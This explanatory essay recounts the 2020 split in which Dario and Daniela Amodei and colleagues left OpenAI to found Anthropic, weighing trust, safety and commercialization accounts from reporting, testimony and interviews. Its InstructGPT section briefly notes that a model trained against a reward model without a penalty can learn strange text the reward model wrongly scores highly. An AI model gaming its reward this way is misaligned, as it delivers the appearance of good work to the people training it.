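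Four months earlier, OpenAI had signed its first deal with Microsoft. Some of the terms surprised safety-minded staff, who learned of them afterwards. Amodei had apparently fought over one term in advance. According to 龙, Roose found that Amodei wanted to protect the assist clause, which OpenAI would most likely carry out by being acquired, and so insisted that Microsoft should have no power to block a future acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either given in to get the deal done or never raised the point, and had then lied about it.

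OpenAI's memo of June 2019 describes Microsoft's effective veto over mergers, which confirms that Amodei did not get the specific safeguard he had asked for in the commercial agreement. The commercialization explanation predicts this outcome. Amodei's suspicion about how he lost is much less certain, because investors commonly ask for such a veto and Microsoft's negotiators might really have refused the safeguard. The dispute was about both safety and trust. In Roose's telling, Amodei added it to a list he had begun to keep of times when he thought Altman had misled him.

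### The quarrels of 2020

The truce that followed the promotion lasted a few months. Then Altman summoned both Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela Amodei called that executive into the room. The executive had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

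If Hagey's sources remember this correctly, Altman either invented a source or withdrew a true claim when it became awkward. Or the executive may have said something but been unwilling to repeat it in front of the people concerned. Hagey gives no explanation from Altman and does not name the people who described the scene. The dispute was about trust and control over what the board heard about its chief executive.

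By March 2020 relations were so tense that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one about Daniela Amodei, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it first to Altman, who called it "tough but fair." She answered it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

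Brockman's complaint gives his view of how the Amodeis ran things. A process that one manager considers a safeguard can look to another like a way of winning arguments. The reported accounts of the reviews describe a dispute about power, but they don't show which processes he meant or whether any concerned safety. The reviews were written, but the public knows them only through Hagey's unnamed sources.

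Others at OpenAI had a similar complaint about Dario Amodei. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would say the company had to do something because it was morally right, and that appeals to safety became a shortcut for winning any argument. People outside the safety teams found this infuriating. According to APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), former colleagues also described him to the *New York Times* as extremely stubborn, and recalled that after an argument he sometimes went to the office library to watch YouTube and calm down.

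Someone who had spoken with Amodei at the time defended the outbursts, telling Roose that there was a new crisis every day and that Altman would do something reckless within 24 hours unless Amodei lost his temper. Both descriptions may be accurate. A person who really believes a decision is dangerous, and no longer trusts the people making it, will raise safety in almost every argument, and colleagues will find it hard to tell whether he is doing so on principle or as a tactic.

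Only two of the reported quarrels among the leaders concern a product. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman for a list of approved customers. Altman sent him one, but Amodei later said he had discovered a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. In 2020, Altman also met the rapper Kanye West and proposed letting him try GPT-3, but Jack Clark stopped the plan. Both stories come from Roose's reporting.

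In the first quarrel, Amodei complained that Altman had concealed something from him. In the second, Clark judged one customer unsuitable and got his way. Neither quarrel was about whether OpenAI should sell GPT-3 at all. The safety team reportedly objected to the API launch itself, but no account describes Amodei fighting Altman over it. Roose reports that Amodei resented OpenAI's decision to commercialize as a departure from its founding promise. That resentment probably affected his view of Altman, whom he considered a two-faced manipulator, and of Brockman, whom he considered reckless and hungry for power, but there is little sign of it in the arguments that people remember.

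### Sutskever's testimony

On 1 October 2025, lawyers in the Musk case questioned Sutskever under oath about a 52-page memo he had written in 2023. He had sent it to OpenAI's independent directors because he thought they should fire Altman. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other," he listed two examples involving Anthropic's future founders, "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya."

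Sutskever testified that Murati had told him Altman had pitted Daniela Amodei against her. The lawyer did not ask what had happened. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo also came from Murati. Sutskever had suggested that the directors talk to several other people, but he had not spoken to a number of the potential witnesses himself. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

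His account of Murati and Daniela Amodei therefore adds no second witness. Murati knew her own dealings with Altman directly, and in May 2026 she testified that he had pitted executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. By then she had her own competing AI company, which gave her some reason to be critical. But she had stayed at OpenAI when the Amodeis left and taken on much of Dario Amodei's role, so she was not defending their decision to leave.

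One of Sutskever's complaints came from first-hand experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Amodei had made a very similar complaint in 2018, and Sutskever was one of the two men Amodei had not wanted in charge. Because they had been on opposite sides of the earlier quarrel, their similar accounts make it less likely that Amodei simply misread a rival.

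Sutskever had written a similar memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. Its accusations are unknown because it was not among the exhibits at the deposition, but it shows that the Amodeis were not alone in having serious complaints about Brockman. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which might have inclined him to protect it.

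Altman denied being dishonest. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked him about accusations by former colleagues, including both Amodeis. According to *WIRED*'s report, *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, he said he did not think he had misled people he did business with, but could not speak for them. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, according to Fortune (2026). His general denial does not establish what he promised to whom in 2018, and the lawsuit did not require the jury to decide that.

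### What Amodei asked for in order to stay

Amodei had considered leaving for DeepMind in 2019, well before the final talks. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on how models improve with size, proposed instead taking the people who cared about safety and starting a company. By late 2020 a group had formed around Amodei. Its seven members had a private Slack channel called "BATNA," short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement," a business school term for what a negotiator will do if talks fail.

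Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Accounts differ on what Amodei wanted in return.

| Reported condition | Evidence | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting directly to the board | Unnamed sources, in Hagey | Power and trust |
| Not having to work with Brockman | Unnamed sources, in Hagey | Trust |
| Running all of OpenAI's research | Sutskever's 2023 memo, discussed under oath | Power |
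| The dismissal of Brockman | Sutskever's 2023 memo, discussed under oath | Power and trust |
| A veto for the safety team over new product releases | Roose's reporting, relayed by 龙 | Safety and commercialization |

The two conditions about Brockman may be versions of the same demand. Brockman was a co-founder and OpenAI's chairman, so if Amodei refused to work with him, one of them would probably have had to leave. Reporting to the board would have freed Amodei from Altman's authority, but if Brockman had stayed, that board would have included him.

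Sutskever testified that he lacked "precise enough knowledge of Dario's conditions," but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. In the memo, he criticized Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. The transcript does not date the conditions, so some may belong to an earlier round of the dispute. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever also had a personal stake in a plan to put Amodei in charge of all research.

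The veto was the only item on the list about products. It would have let the safety team stop a launch like that of the API, even if customers or Microsoft wanted it to go ahead. If Altman refused it, that would be good evidence that safety-minded staff lost something specific because of commercialization. But Amodei expected Altman to reject most of the conditions and hoped that making them would force a compromise, according to 龙. The veto may therefore have been partly a bargaining position. It would also have given Amodei's allies more power and appealed to anyone who no longer trusted Altman to decide when a model was safe.

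In Hagey's account, Dario Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. The veto would have tightened control of products but resolved neither issue, so it probably would not have kept him at OpenAI. Once it was clear that Altman would not agree to Amodei's terms, the group hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over their exit.

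## Who left, who stayed and what changed at OpenAI

Dario Amodei's colleagues learned at a staff meeting in December 2020 that he was leaving. OpenAI announced his departure publicly on 29 December, in a notice that opened with GPT-3 and the API and did not mention a dispute. Amodei had thanked Altman at the meeting and told his coworkers that "we share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence." Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship with the new project "for years to come."

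OpenAI credited Amodei, who was leaving, with setting its research direction jointly with Sutskever. It did not name the others, and said only that "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project with him that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. The group turned out to be about a dozen people.

### Counting the people who left

Most accounts give Anthropic seven founders. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, counts the two Amodeis and "five other former OpenAI employees." Other lists add an eighth, Benjamin Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic left him out of the founders who control its votes when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, but told a reporter that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).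 The other seven hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

Several people who were not founders also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Hagey wrote that "nearly a dozen other employees" left with the Amodeis, which would make about thirteen in all. Career profiles and posts from early 2021 give thirteen names.

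| Name | Role at OpenAI | First role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Co-founder, chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Co-founder, president |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Co-founder, policy |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Co-founder, interpretability research |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Co-founder, engineering |
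| Sam McCandlish | Research lead, scaling | Co-founder, research |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant, scaling | Co-founder, research |
| Benjamin Mann | Engineer on GPT-3 | Co-founder in some accounts, engineering |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff, safety | Technical staff |
| Danny Hernandez | Policy team | Technical staff |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team | Technical staff |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | Technical staff |
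| Kamal Ndousse | Unclear | Technical staff |

Kaplan was a consultant, so twelve of the thirteen were employees. Some accounts give eleven, and the total depends on how late someone could leave and still be counted. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, used LinkedIn profiles to date Daniela Amodei's exit to December, Joseph's to January and Askell's to February. Some longer lists include a few people who had left OpenAI earlier and also joined Anthropic.

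### How much of OpenAI this was

OpenAI did not publish its headcount for late 2020. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year lists 11 employees, but they worked for the charity, and nearly everyone else worked for OpenAI LP. Websites that collect company data disagree widely. Zippia's *OpenAI overview* lists 120 employees without giving a date, while Mortensen (2024) gives 250 for 2020 without a source.

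A better estimate of OpenAI's size in December 2020 comes from its staff numbers before and after that date. It had around 100 employees in March 2019. By August 2022 it had about 145 researchers, roughly half its staff, so its total was near 290. Steady growth between those dates would put it at 170 to 200 people in December 2020. Twelve employees would then be 6% or 7% of the staff. With the two websites' figures, the share could be as low as 5% or as high as 10%.

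The loss was much heavier in some parts of the laboratory than in others.

| Group | Size | Went to Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees, late 2020 | About 170 to 200 | 12 | 6% to 7% |
| Authors of the GPT-3 paper | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| Authors of the January 2020 paper on scaling laws | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Alignment team, late 2020 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Policy team | Unknown, but 15 researchers in mid-2022 | 3 | At least 20%, if the team was no larger in 2020 |

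The scaling laws paper, which Kaplan led, measured how a language model improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. OpenAI relied on that work to justify building GPT-3. Judged by this work, the people who left were above all specialists in making language models bigger, and OpenAI's rivals would have wanted them for that reason alone.

The alignment team was the main group trying to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2020, its seven members wrote a paper with Dario Amodei and Alec Radford on training models to summarize text. None of the seven went to Anthropic, and four still worked at OpenAI in mid-2022. This contradicts the claim by the producers of *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, a podcast interview with Mann, that he left "with the entire safety team."

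The claim is much closer to true of the managers. Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams. Her brother Dario had led the safety team before his promotions and still helped direct alignment research. Olah ran interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer, and Clark ran policy. Paul Christiano, the head of the alignment team, also left that winter but did not join Anthropic. Within about two months, OpenAI had lost almost every senior manager responsible for safety, while most of the alignment researchers under them stayed.

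Counting only the safety teams also leaves out people such as Brown, who built GPT-3 and cared about catastrophic risk. Nobody has published a list of all the staff who had that concern, so the share of them who left is unknown. Safety-minded staff were a minority of the company. Even in 2022, most employees had not joined mainly to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction.

### Those who stayed, went elsewhere or arrived

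Christiano left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, a few months later. He had led the early work on training AI systems from human feedback, which became central to OpenAI's products. He has said that many safety-focused colleagues pushed back against decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was connected to many of the departures, though not directly to his own. He had similar worries but did not want to join the Amodeis' company. Daniel Ziegler, another member of the alignment team, went to Redwood Research, a new safety laboratory.

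OpenAI replaced Christiano quickly. Readers of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* were still asking what alignment research remained at the company when one of them reported that Jan Leike had joined to lead the team. Leike came from DeepMind and already knew the method he would work on, because he had written the 2017 paper on human feedback with Christiano, Dario Amodei and Brown.

Others stayed, including Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe of the alignment team, who kept working on human feedback, and Miles Brundage, who remained in policy research. Sutskever, who was not considered an ally of the Amodeis, was spending half his time on safety by mid-2022. Some new hires were at least as worried as the people who had left. They included Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on how advanced AI might develop and how to govern it. A researcher who posts as william s joined the alignment team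 in 2021 and helped train language models to find mistakes in other models' writing.

As the field of AI safety grew, new recruits added to Anthropic's staff and also "restocked OpenAI's Safety clan," Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her history of OpenAI. People on online forums encouraged others to take jobs at the laboratories that seemed most in need of watchdogs, including OpenAI. More money also helped, as funding for safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

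Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021, which ended the board's family tie to Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for his philanthropy, became a director that September, so the board still had a member with a background in AI risk.

### Murati's combined role

Murati took over research as senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Sutskever remained chief scientist and continued to give scientific direction, but the management of research changed. Until December 2020, Dario Amodei had run research, his sister had overseen safety and policy, and Murati had worked on the API. Now the executive responsible for research also had to build products and manage partnerships, by far the most important of which was with Microsoft.

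OpenAI said the purpose was "to put greater focus on the integration of research, product, and safety." Altman called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of Murati's new job. Murati said OpenAI would carefully use its models to improve existing products and create new ones, learning about safe deployment in the process. It would also keep publishing research on the effects of AI, independent of its immediate product goals.

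There was a sensible case for this arrangement, since researchers who never see how customers use a model can spend years on the wrong dangers, and a product team that works alongside safety researchers may catch problems before launch. But it also meant that one manager could end up deciding between caution and revenue, with no executive of equal rank whose main job was to argue for caution. Daniela Amodei had held that role, at least formally. Readers could not tell from the notice who would now have it.

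About eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Leadership team update* praised Murati for bringing the three functions together. Brad Lightcap became chief operating officer and was asked to sharpen the company's commercial strategy. Brockman became president. The Amodeis had kept him off the language project, but after they left he became central to it, and he was spending his time training OpenAI's flagship systems.

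### Products after the split

Two weeks before the notice, in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman described GPT-3 and the API as the first general-purpose system OpenAI had made with immediate commercial use. In January 2021 the company showed DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions. By March, when Altman agreed to the second Microsoft deal, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and OpenAI said they were generating 4.5 billion words a day.

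OpenAI then trained Codex, a version of GPT-3 specialized in writing software, the skill that had reportedly worried its safety team most. Microsoft used Codex in GitHub Copilot in June, and OpenAI offered it to its own customers in August. In November OpenAI ended the API's waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up without individual approval. It said progress on safety had made this possible, citing filters and models that followed instructions better.

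Donations to OpenAI's charity fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020, according to the tax return it signed in November 2021. On that return, the charity still described its goal in the words of its 2015 founding notice, though the company it controlled now depended on investors.

OpenAI had begun selling its models while the Amodeis were still there, and Codex and the wider API were the obvious next steps. The Amodeis' departure may have removed some resistance, but what followed doesn't look like a sharp change in direction.

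### InstructGPT

OpenAI's most important safety research of the period became a product in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of models trained to do what the user asked. GPT-3 was trained to predict likely continuations of a prompt, which were often not what the user wanted. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce a list of similar requests, because such lists exist on the internet. Customers had to write careful prompts to get around this.

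The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, many of them from API customers. They trained GPT-3 to imitate answers to about 13,000 prompts. Then they had the model write several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.

They used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers the way a contractor would. If it gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, its predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

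In the last stage, GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved far from the version trained to imitate the contractors, because a model trained without one can learn to produce strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They chose InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only information from a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models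 the default for its API customers.

This was good value for a business, since an inexpensive round of human feedback had improved the product more than a hundredfold increase in size. It also supported part of Murati's argument, because customers' prompts had given the researchers realistic material to work with. But doing what users want is only part of safety. When asked for abusive text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did, and it generally followed instructions even when the result could cause harm.

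Christiano and Askell were among the paper's twenty authors, although both had left OpenAI by the time it came out. Ouyang, Wu and Lowe, who had worked under Christiano, were also authors, as was Leike. OpenAI's best-known alignment result therefore owes much to a programme that began before the Amodeis left and to people who did not follow them.

### Lost, rebuilt or put to commercial use

OpenAI's clearest loss was in interpretability. In its tax return for 2020, OpenAI listed Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons in several networks respond to, among the year's research accomplishments. After Olah left, most interpretability research at the company stopped. Several of his former team members stayed but moved to other work. OpenAI's leaders could have revived the research but did not. Still, a small team that loses the field's best-known researcher can break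 up without anyone deciding to close it.

OpenAI's alignment research grew from a seven-person team in 2020 to about 30 people by mid-2022, when another 15 worked on policy research and 100 on capabilities. The later alignment figure covers several teams, so the comparison somewhat overstates the growth. Critics outside OpenAI also objected to counting InstructGPT and WebGPT, a model that looked up answers on the web, as safety research. They argued that both mainly made AI more useful, and that training WebGPT to act on the internet set a bad precedent. One critic estimated that OpenAI had only around ten full-time safety researchers.

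The lower figure seems too harsh. The leader of the WebGPT project wanted to study how to make models truthful and how people could check answers they could not easily verify. In September 2021, Wu and colleagues tackled a related problem by training a model to summarize whole books. It summarized short passages, then combined those summaries into longer ones, so that a person could check each step without reading the book. Only about 5% of its finished summaries matched the average quality of a human's, and nobody needed that result to sell API access. Later work on models that criticize each other's writing was also meant to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

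The research that flourished was mostly the kind that could improve a product. Hao points out that scaling laws, code generation and human feedback all began as safety projects and together made OpenAI's models commercially compelling. In *Gods and Demons*, she writes that many of the people most worried about catastrophe came to feel that the company had co-opted their work. OpenAI used human feedback again to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, less than two years after the split.

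Dario Amodei had less reason to be surprised than some others who felt that way. He had wanted language models partly because they were good enough for people to give feedback on, so a useful model was always part of the plan. The dispute was over what to do with such a model. The growth in alignment staff is weak evidence on that question, because 30 researchers can improve a model without having the right to stop its release. Amodei had reportedly asked for the safety team to have that right. OpenAI gave Leike a team to run but did not announce that the team could block a release.

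## The reasons the founders have given

### The farewell memo

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo sorting AI companies into two types. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which expected to make the world better by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

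Hagey gives the fullest description of the memo. In *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz mentions a document in which Amodei compared "M" companies with "P" companies, which is probably the same memo or a forerunner of it. Kantrowitz lists it among the long essays that some colleagues found inspiring and others heavy-handed.

Amodei wrote the memo before Anthropic existed, but he was about to start a rival to OpenAI and had reason to make his plan attractive to colleagues who might join him.

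In the memo, Amodei complained that OpenAI leaned too far toward the market. He did not object to selling AI as such, since his ideal company still gave a quarter of itself to the market. It is unclear what he meant the quarter to measure. If he meant staff, a laboratory of 200 people would have 50 working on products. It could still release every model its customers wanted, because the share of staff working on products does not determine who decides on releases. Neither published description of the memo mentions Amodei discussing anyone's honesty.

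### 2021 and 2022, before Anthropic had a product

An early press account linked the split to Microsoft's $1 billion investment. *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's page of public notes on the company, quotes the account's central claim. Two people familiar with the split said it "followed differences over the group's direction" after the investment. By this account, the dispute came after the investment, but not necessarily because of it.

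The Amodeis explained why they left in a March 2022 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. Daniela said the founders had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who shared one vision of AI research and safety. Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety." He said they had been pursuing it inside a larger organization and came to want one that "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind."

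The founders wanted safety research to happen on the largest models because some behaviour appears only at a certain size. Dario gave the example of adding two three-digit numbers. A model with 5 billion parameters always got the sum wrong, while one with 100 billion got it right 70% or 80% of the time. Daniela described a similar change in false answers. When a small model lacked the right answer, it would contradict itself under repeated questioning, but a larger one could keep giving the same false answer until the questioner found the right way to expose it. If dangers can also appear suddenly with size, researchers who study only small models will miss them. Dario therefore treated a large model as part of a laboratory's infrastructure, like its computers or its office, and thought what mattered was how people used it.

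This account gives only the plan-based explanation and does not criticize OpenAI's leaders. Dario even said that safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain were doing good work within larger companies. He claimed Anthropic would differ because the whole organization would serve the safety objective.

In March 2022, the Amodeis were competing with OpenAI for researchers, and part of the interview was about jobs at Anthropic. They were not yet competing for customers, because Anthropic had no product. They also had reasons to be polite, since they had negotiated their exit through lawyers, on terms that are not public, and former colleagues still worked at OpenAI. Their silence about Altman is therefore weak evidence that they trusted him.

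### Two beliefs in 2023, and a denial in 2024

In July 2023, when Anthropic's chatbot Claude was competing with ChatGPT, Jeremy Kahn asked Dario Amodei on stage why he had left OpenAI. Amodei described a group there who held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers used more computing. They also thought scaling would not be enough, because more computing does not determine a model's values. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) introduced the interview as covering his "concerns with OpenAI," but he names none in the transcript.

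Dario Amodei was more specific in November 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him the same question. He replied that people were wrong to say the group had left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, or that they disliked commercialization. He had helped build GPT-3 and had been involved in selling it. "It's more, again, about how do you do it?" he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He wanted a cautious and honest path to powerful AI, and he asked how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting."

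He would not say whether he thought his former bosses were dishonest. "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows?" he said. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, especially your boss's. He said it was better to leave with people you trusted, carry out your own vision, and let other companies copy whatever worked.

Amodei had an interest in denying that he left OpenAI over Microsoft's investment. Anthropic had by then raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so saying otherwise would have invited a charge of hypocrisy. The denial was also narrower than it sounded. He acknowledged that there had been many questions about "exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft," and he had reportedly fought to keep Microsoft from being able to block an acquisition. His farewell memo is harder to reconcile with what he told Fridman. In it he called OpenAI a market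 company and wanted one that was only one-quarter market, which was a serious complaint about how commercial OpenAI was becoming.

### Opposing a sale and distrusting the seller

Amodei's distinction between whether to commercialize and how to do it is real. Suppose OpenAI had offered its staff a revised Microsoft deal that provided the same money but gave OpenAI a written right to withhold any model it considered unsafe. Staff who opposed commercialization would still have objected to depending on an investor who expected a return. Those who wanted safer terms would have been satisfied. Those who distrusted Altman might have rejected even the revised deal, expecting him to trade the right away in the next negotiation or describe it inaccurately to staff.

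The three positions are hard to tell apart in daily work because all three people would have spoken against the original deal. The difference is what would have changed each person's mind. A contract would have been enough for the second person, but the third needed different leaders. Amodei's reported conditions for staying fit both of these positions, since they included a safety veto and a reporting line that bypassed Altman. None of the conditions would have stopped OpenAI from selling its models.

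His denial therefore rules out only the simplest form of the commercialization explanation, that the founders disliked making money from AI. People who accept commerce can still be overruled when their company goes ahead with a deal or a launch without the protection they asked for. "We did not trust them to commercialize safely" could describe people who had been overruled in this way, or people who had lost no particular argument but expected to lose the important ones later.

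### The other founders, late 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's seven founders discussed the departure in a late 2024 Anthropic video. The transcript does not label the speakers. One said that none of them had wanted to found a company but they felt it was their duty, and another that they "couldn't keep doing what we were doing" where they were. One founder said they acted when they did because GPT-3 and the scaling laws had let them see what was coming, and because unless they did something soon, they would reach a point after which they could no longer change the environment.

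The most revealing account comes from a founder who had not wanted to leave. The founder had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could focus on safety, and said that over time it "maybe wasn't as good a fit." But they doubted that another AI laboratory would be good for the world, and argued for a long time that the group should start a nonprofit devoted only to safety research. The founder said that being honest about the practical constraints changed their mind. So at least one founder was uneasy about commercial AI at both companies, which Dario Amodei's denial on behalf of the whole group obscures.

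The same founder said of the decision to leave, "I really trusted Dario and Daniela on that." Daniela has since said that she and her brother managed all five of the other founders at OpenAI, most of whom had reported to both of them. The seven accounts are therefore not independent judgments of Altman. Some of the founders may have known about his conduct mainly from the Amodeis, and followed them because they had been good managers.

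In March 2025 Dario criticized OpenAI's leaders more directly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said they had accepted the argument for scaling, though many others inside and outside the company had not. He said his group had also concluded that such an important technology had to be built in the right way, which meant making unpredictable models reliable and thinking about what people and governments would do with them. OpenAI's founders had claimed they would do this, but his group did not feel that the company's leaders were "taking these things seriously." He declined to go into the reasons. The interviewer had just remarked that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, so Dario had a strong incentive to stress the contrast with OpenAI.

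Benjamin Mann, whom some accounts count as an eighth founder, gave the plainest safety explanation. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), the transcript of a July 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, he said the group felt "safety wasn't the top priority" at OpenAI. He recalled Altman saying that the company had three tribes, for safety, research and the startup, that needed to be kept in check with each other. Mann thought this approach wrongly treated safety as the interest of one faction. He believed it should have been everyone's purpose, because OpenAI's stated mission was to make the arrival of AGI safe and beneficial.

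Altman's remark can be read more kindly, as a wish to limit commercial pressure as well as caution, because it included keeping the startup tribe in check. OpenAI did contain people who wanted different things. But Mann's complaint is hard to dismiss as a researcher's distaste for business, because he did a good deal of the commercial work himself. He had given Microsoft demonstrations that helped OpenAI raise the $1 billion, and had later moved GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems. By his account, he left because of OpenAI's priorities.

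### The 2025 interview on sincerity

Ten days later, on 30 July 2025, Kantrowitz released an interview in which Dario Amodei said what he had declined to say to Fridman (Big Technology Podcast, *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, 2025). Amodei said he had worked at companies that were not really run to improve the world. He said they had a story about doing so that was "often used for recruiting," but that over the years he came to see it "was not sincere." Kantrowitz said Amodei clearly meant OpenAI, and Amodei did not dispute it.

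Amodei had run the GPT-3 project with about half of OpenAI's computing power. Kantrowitz then reasonably objected that the person building the models was best placed to make them safe, and that by leaving, Amodei gave up that position to people who would carry on without him. Amodei agreed that OpenAI would have carried on, but replied that building a model had not given him control over its release, or over how the company was governed, whom it employed and what it told the public.

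His reasoning began with his research on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which he and his colleagues had built partly to test training from human feedback, a method that had not worked on the smaller GPT-1. They concluded that work on a model's safety could not be separated from work on its abilities. A researcher could not make OpenAI safer simply by choosing safety projects, because those projects also made its models more capable. Much therefore depended on the company's leaders, who decided matters such as when to release a model and when to keep studying it privately. He said that someone working under dishonest leaders is "just contributing to something bad."

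This argument connects the safety explanation to the trust explanation. If laboratories do similar research, the character of their leaders becomes a safety question. One weakness is that the argument would justify leaving almost any company whose leaders one disliked. Amodei offered no example in that exchange of a release that OpenAI's leaders had got wrong, so listeners had to trust his judgment of their sincerity.

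Jack Clark described the same period in less moral terms. He told Kantrowitz that the group spent half its time "trying to convince other people of views that we held" and the other half working. That might lead someone to leave even if the people they were trying to convince were honest. Clark also explained why Amodei worried more as the models improved. He said Amodei had assumed the technology would work, and a person who expects AI to become as smart as a human "can't help but be concerned" about safety.

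### OpenAI's side

OpenAI and Altman have said much less about why the group left. In December 2020 the company presented the departure as a friendly difference over how much to focus on products. Its tone had changed by 2025, when a spokesperson answered Amodei's criticisms for Kantrowitz's profile. The spokesperson said OpenAI wanted all people to benefit from AI, and criticized those who call it "too risky for anyone but themselves" to develop. The spokesperson added that the way OpenAI raised money, chose partners and launched models was now normal for AI companies, "including at Anthropic."

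The comparison with Anthropic is a strong answer to the claim that the founders left because they opposed big investors or commercial releases. It does not answer the charge that OpenAI's leaders were insincere, since two companies can sign similar deals while only one is honest with its staff. The spokesperson responded to a complaint Amodei says he never had and did not address the charge of insincerity he had just made. Altman addressed honesty in court in 2026, but only in general terms.

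The first half of the spokesperson's reply resembles an older suspicion that Kantrowitz found among some people at OpenAI, who saw Amodei's focus on safety as a way to control the whole company. His reported demand to run all of its research gives that view some support. So does his argument that safety depends on who makes the decisions, because anyone who believes it has a principled reason to want to make those decisions. Amodei has called a related accusation, that he thinks only Anthropic should build AI, an "outrageous lie."

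OpenAI's account of the split grew harsher over the same years as Amodei's. In 2020 OpenAI needed to reassure Microsoft, customers and its remaining safety staff, and it suited everyone to describe the parting as friendly. By 2025 Anthropic was taking business from OpenAI, which stood to gain if people thought its rival's founders were self-important.

### Whether trust replaced safety in 2026

By early 2026 both companies were preparing to go public, and Amodei was no longer careful in how he talked about his former employer. Hagey reported that Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff and wrote that he had often seen the same pattern of behaviour from Altman. Anthropic internally called its brand strategy the "healthy alternative," and it ran a Super Bowl advertisement that attacked OpenAI, without naming it, for putting ads in its chatbot.

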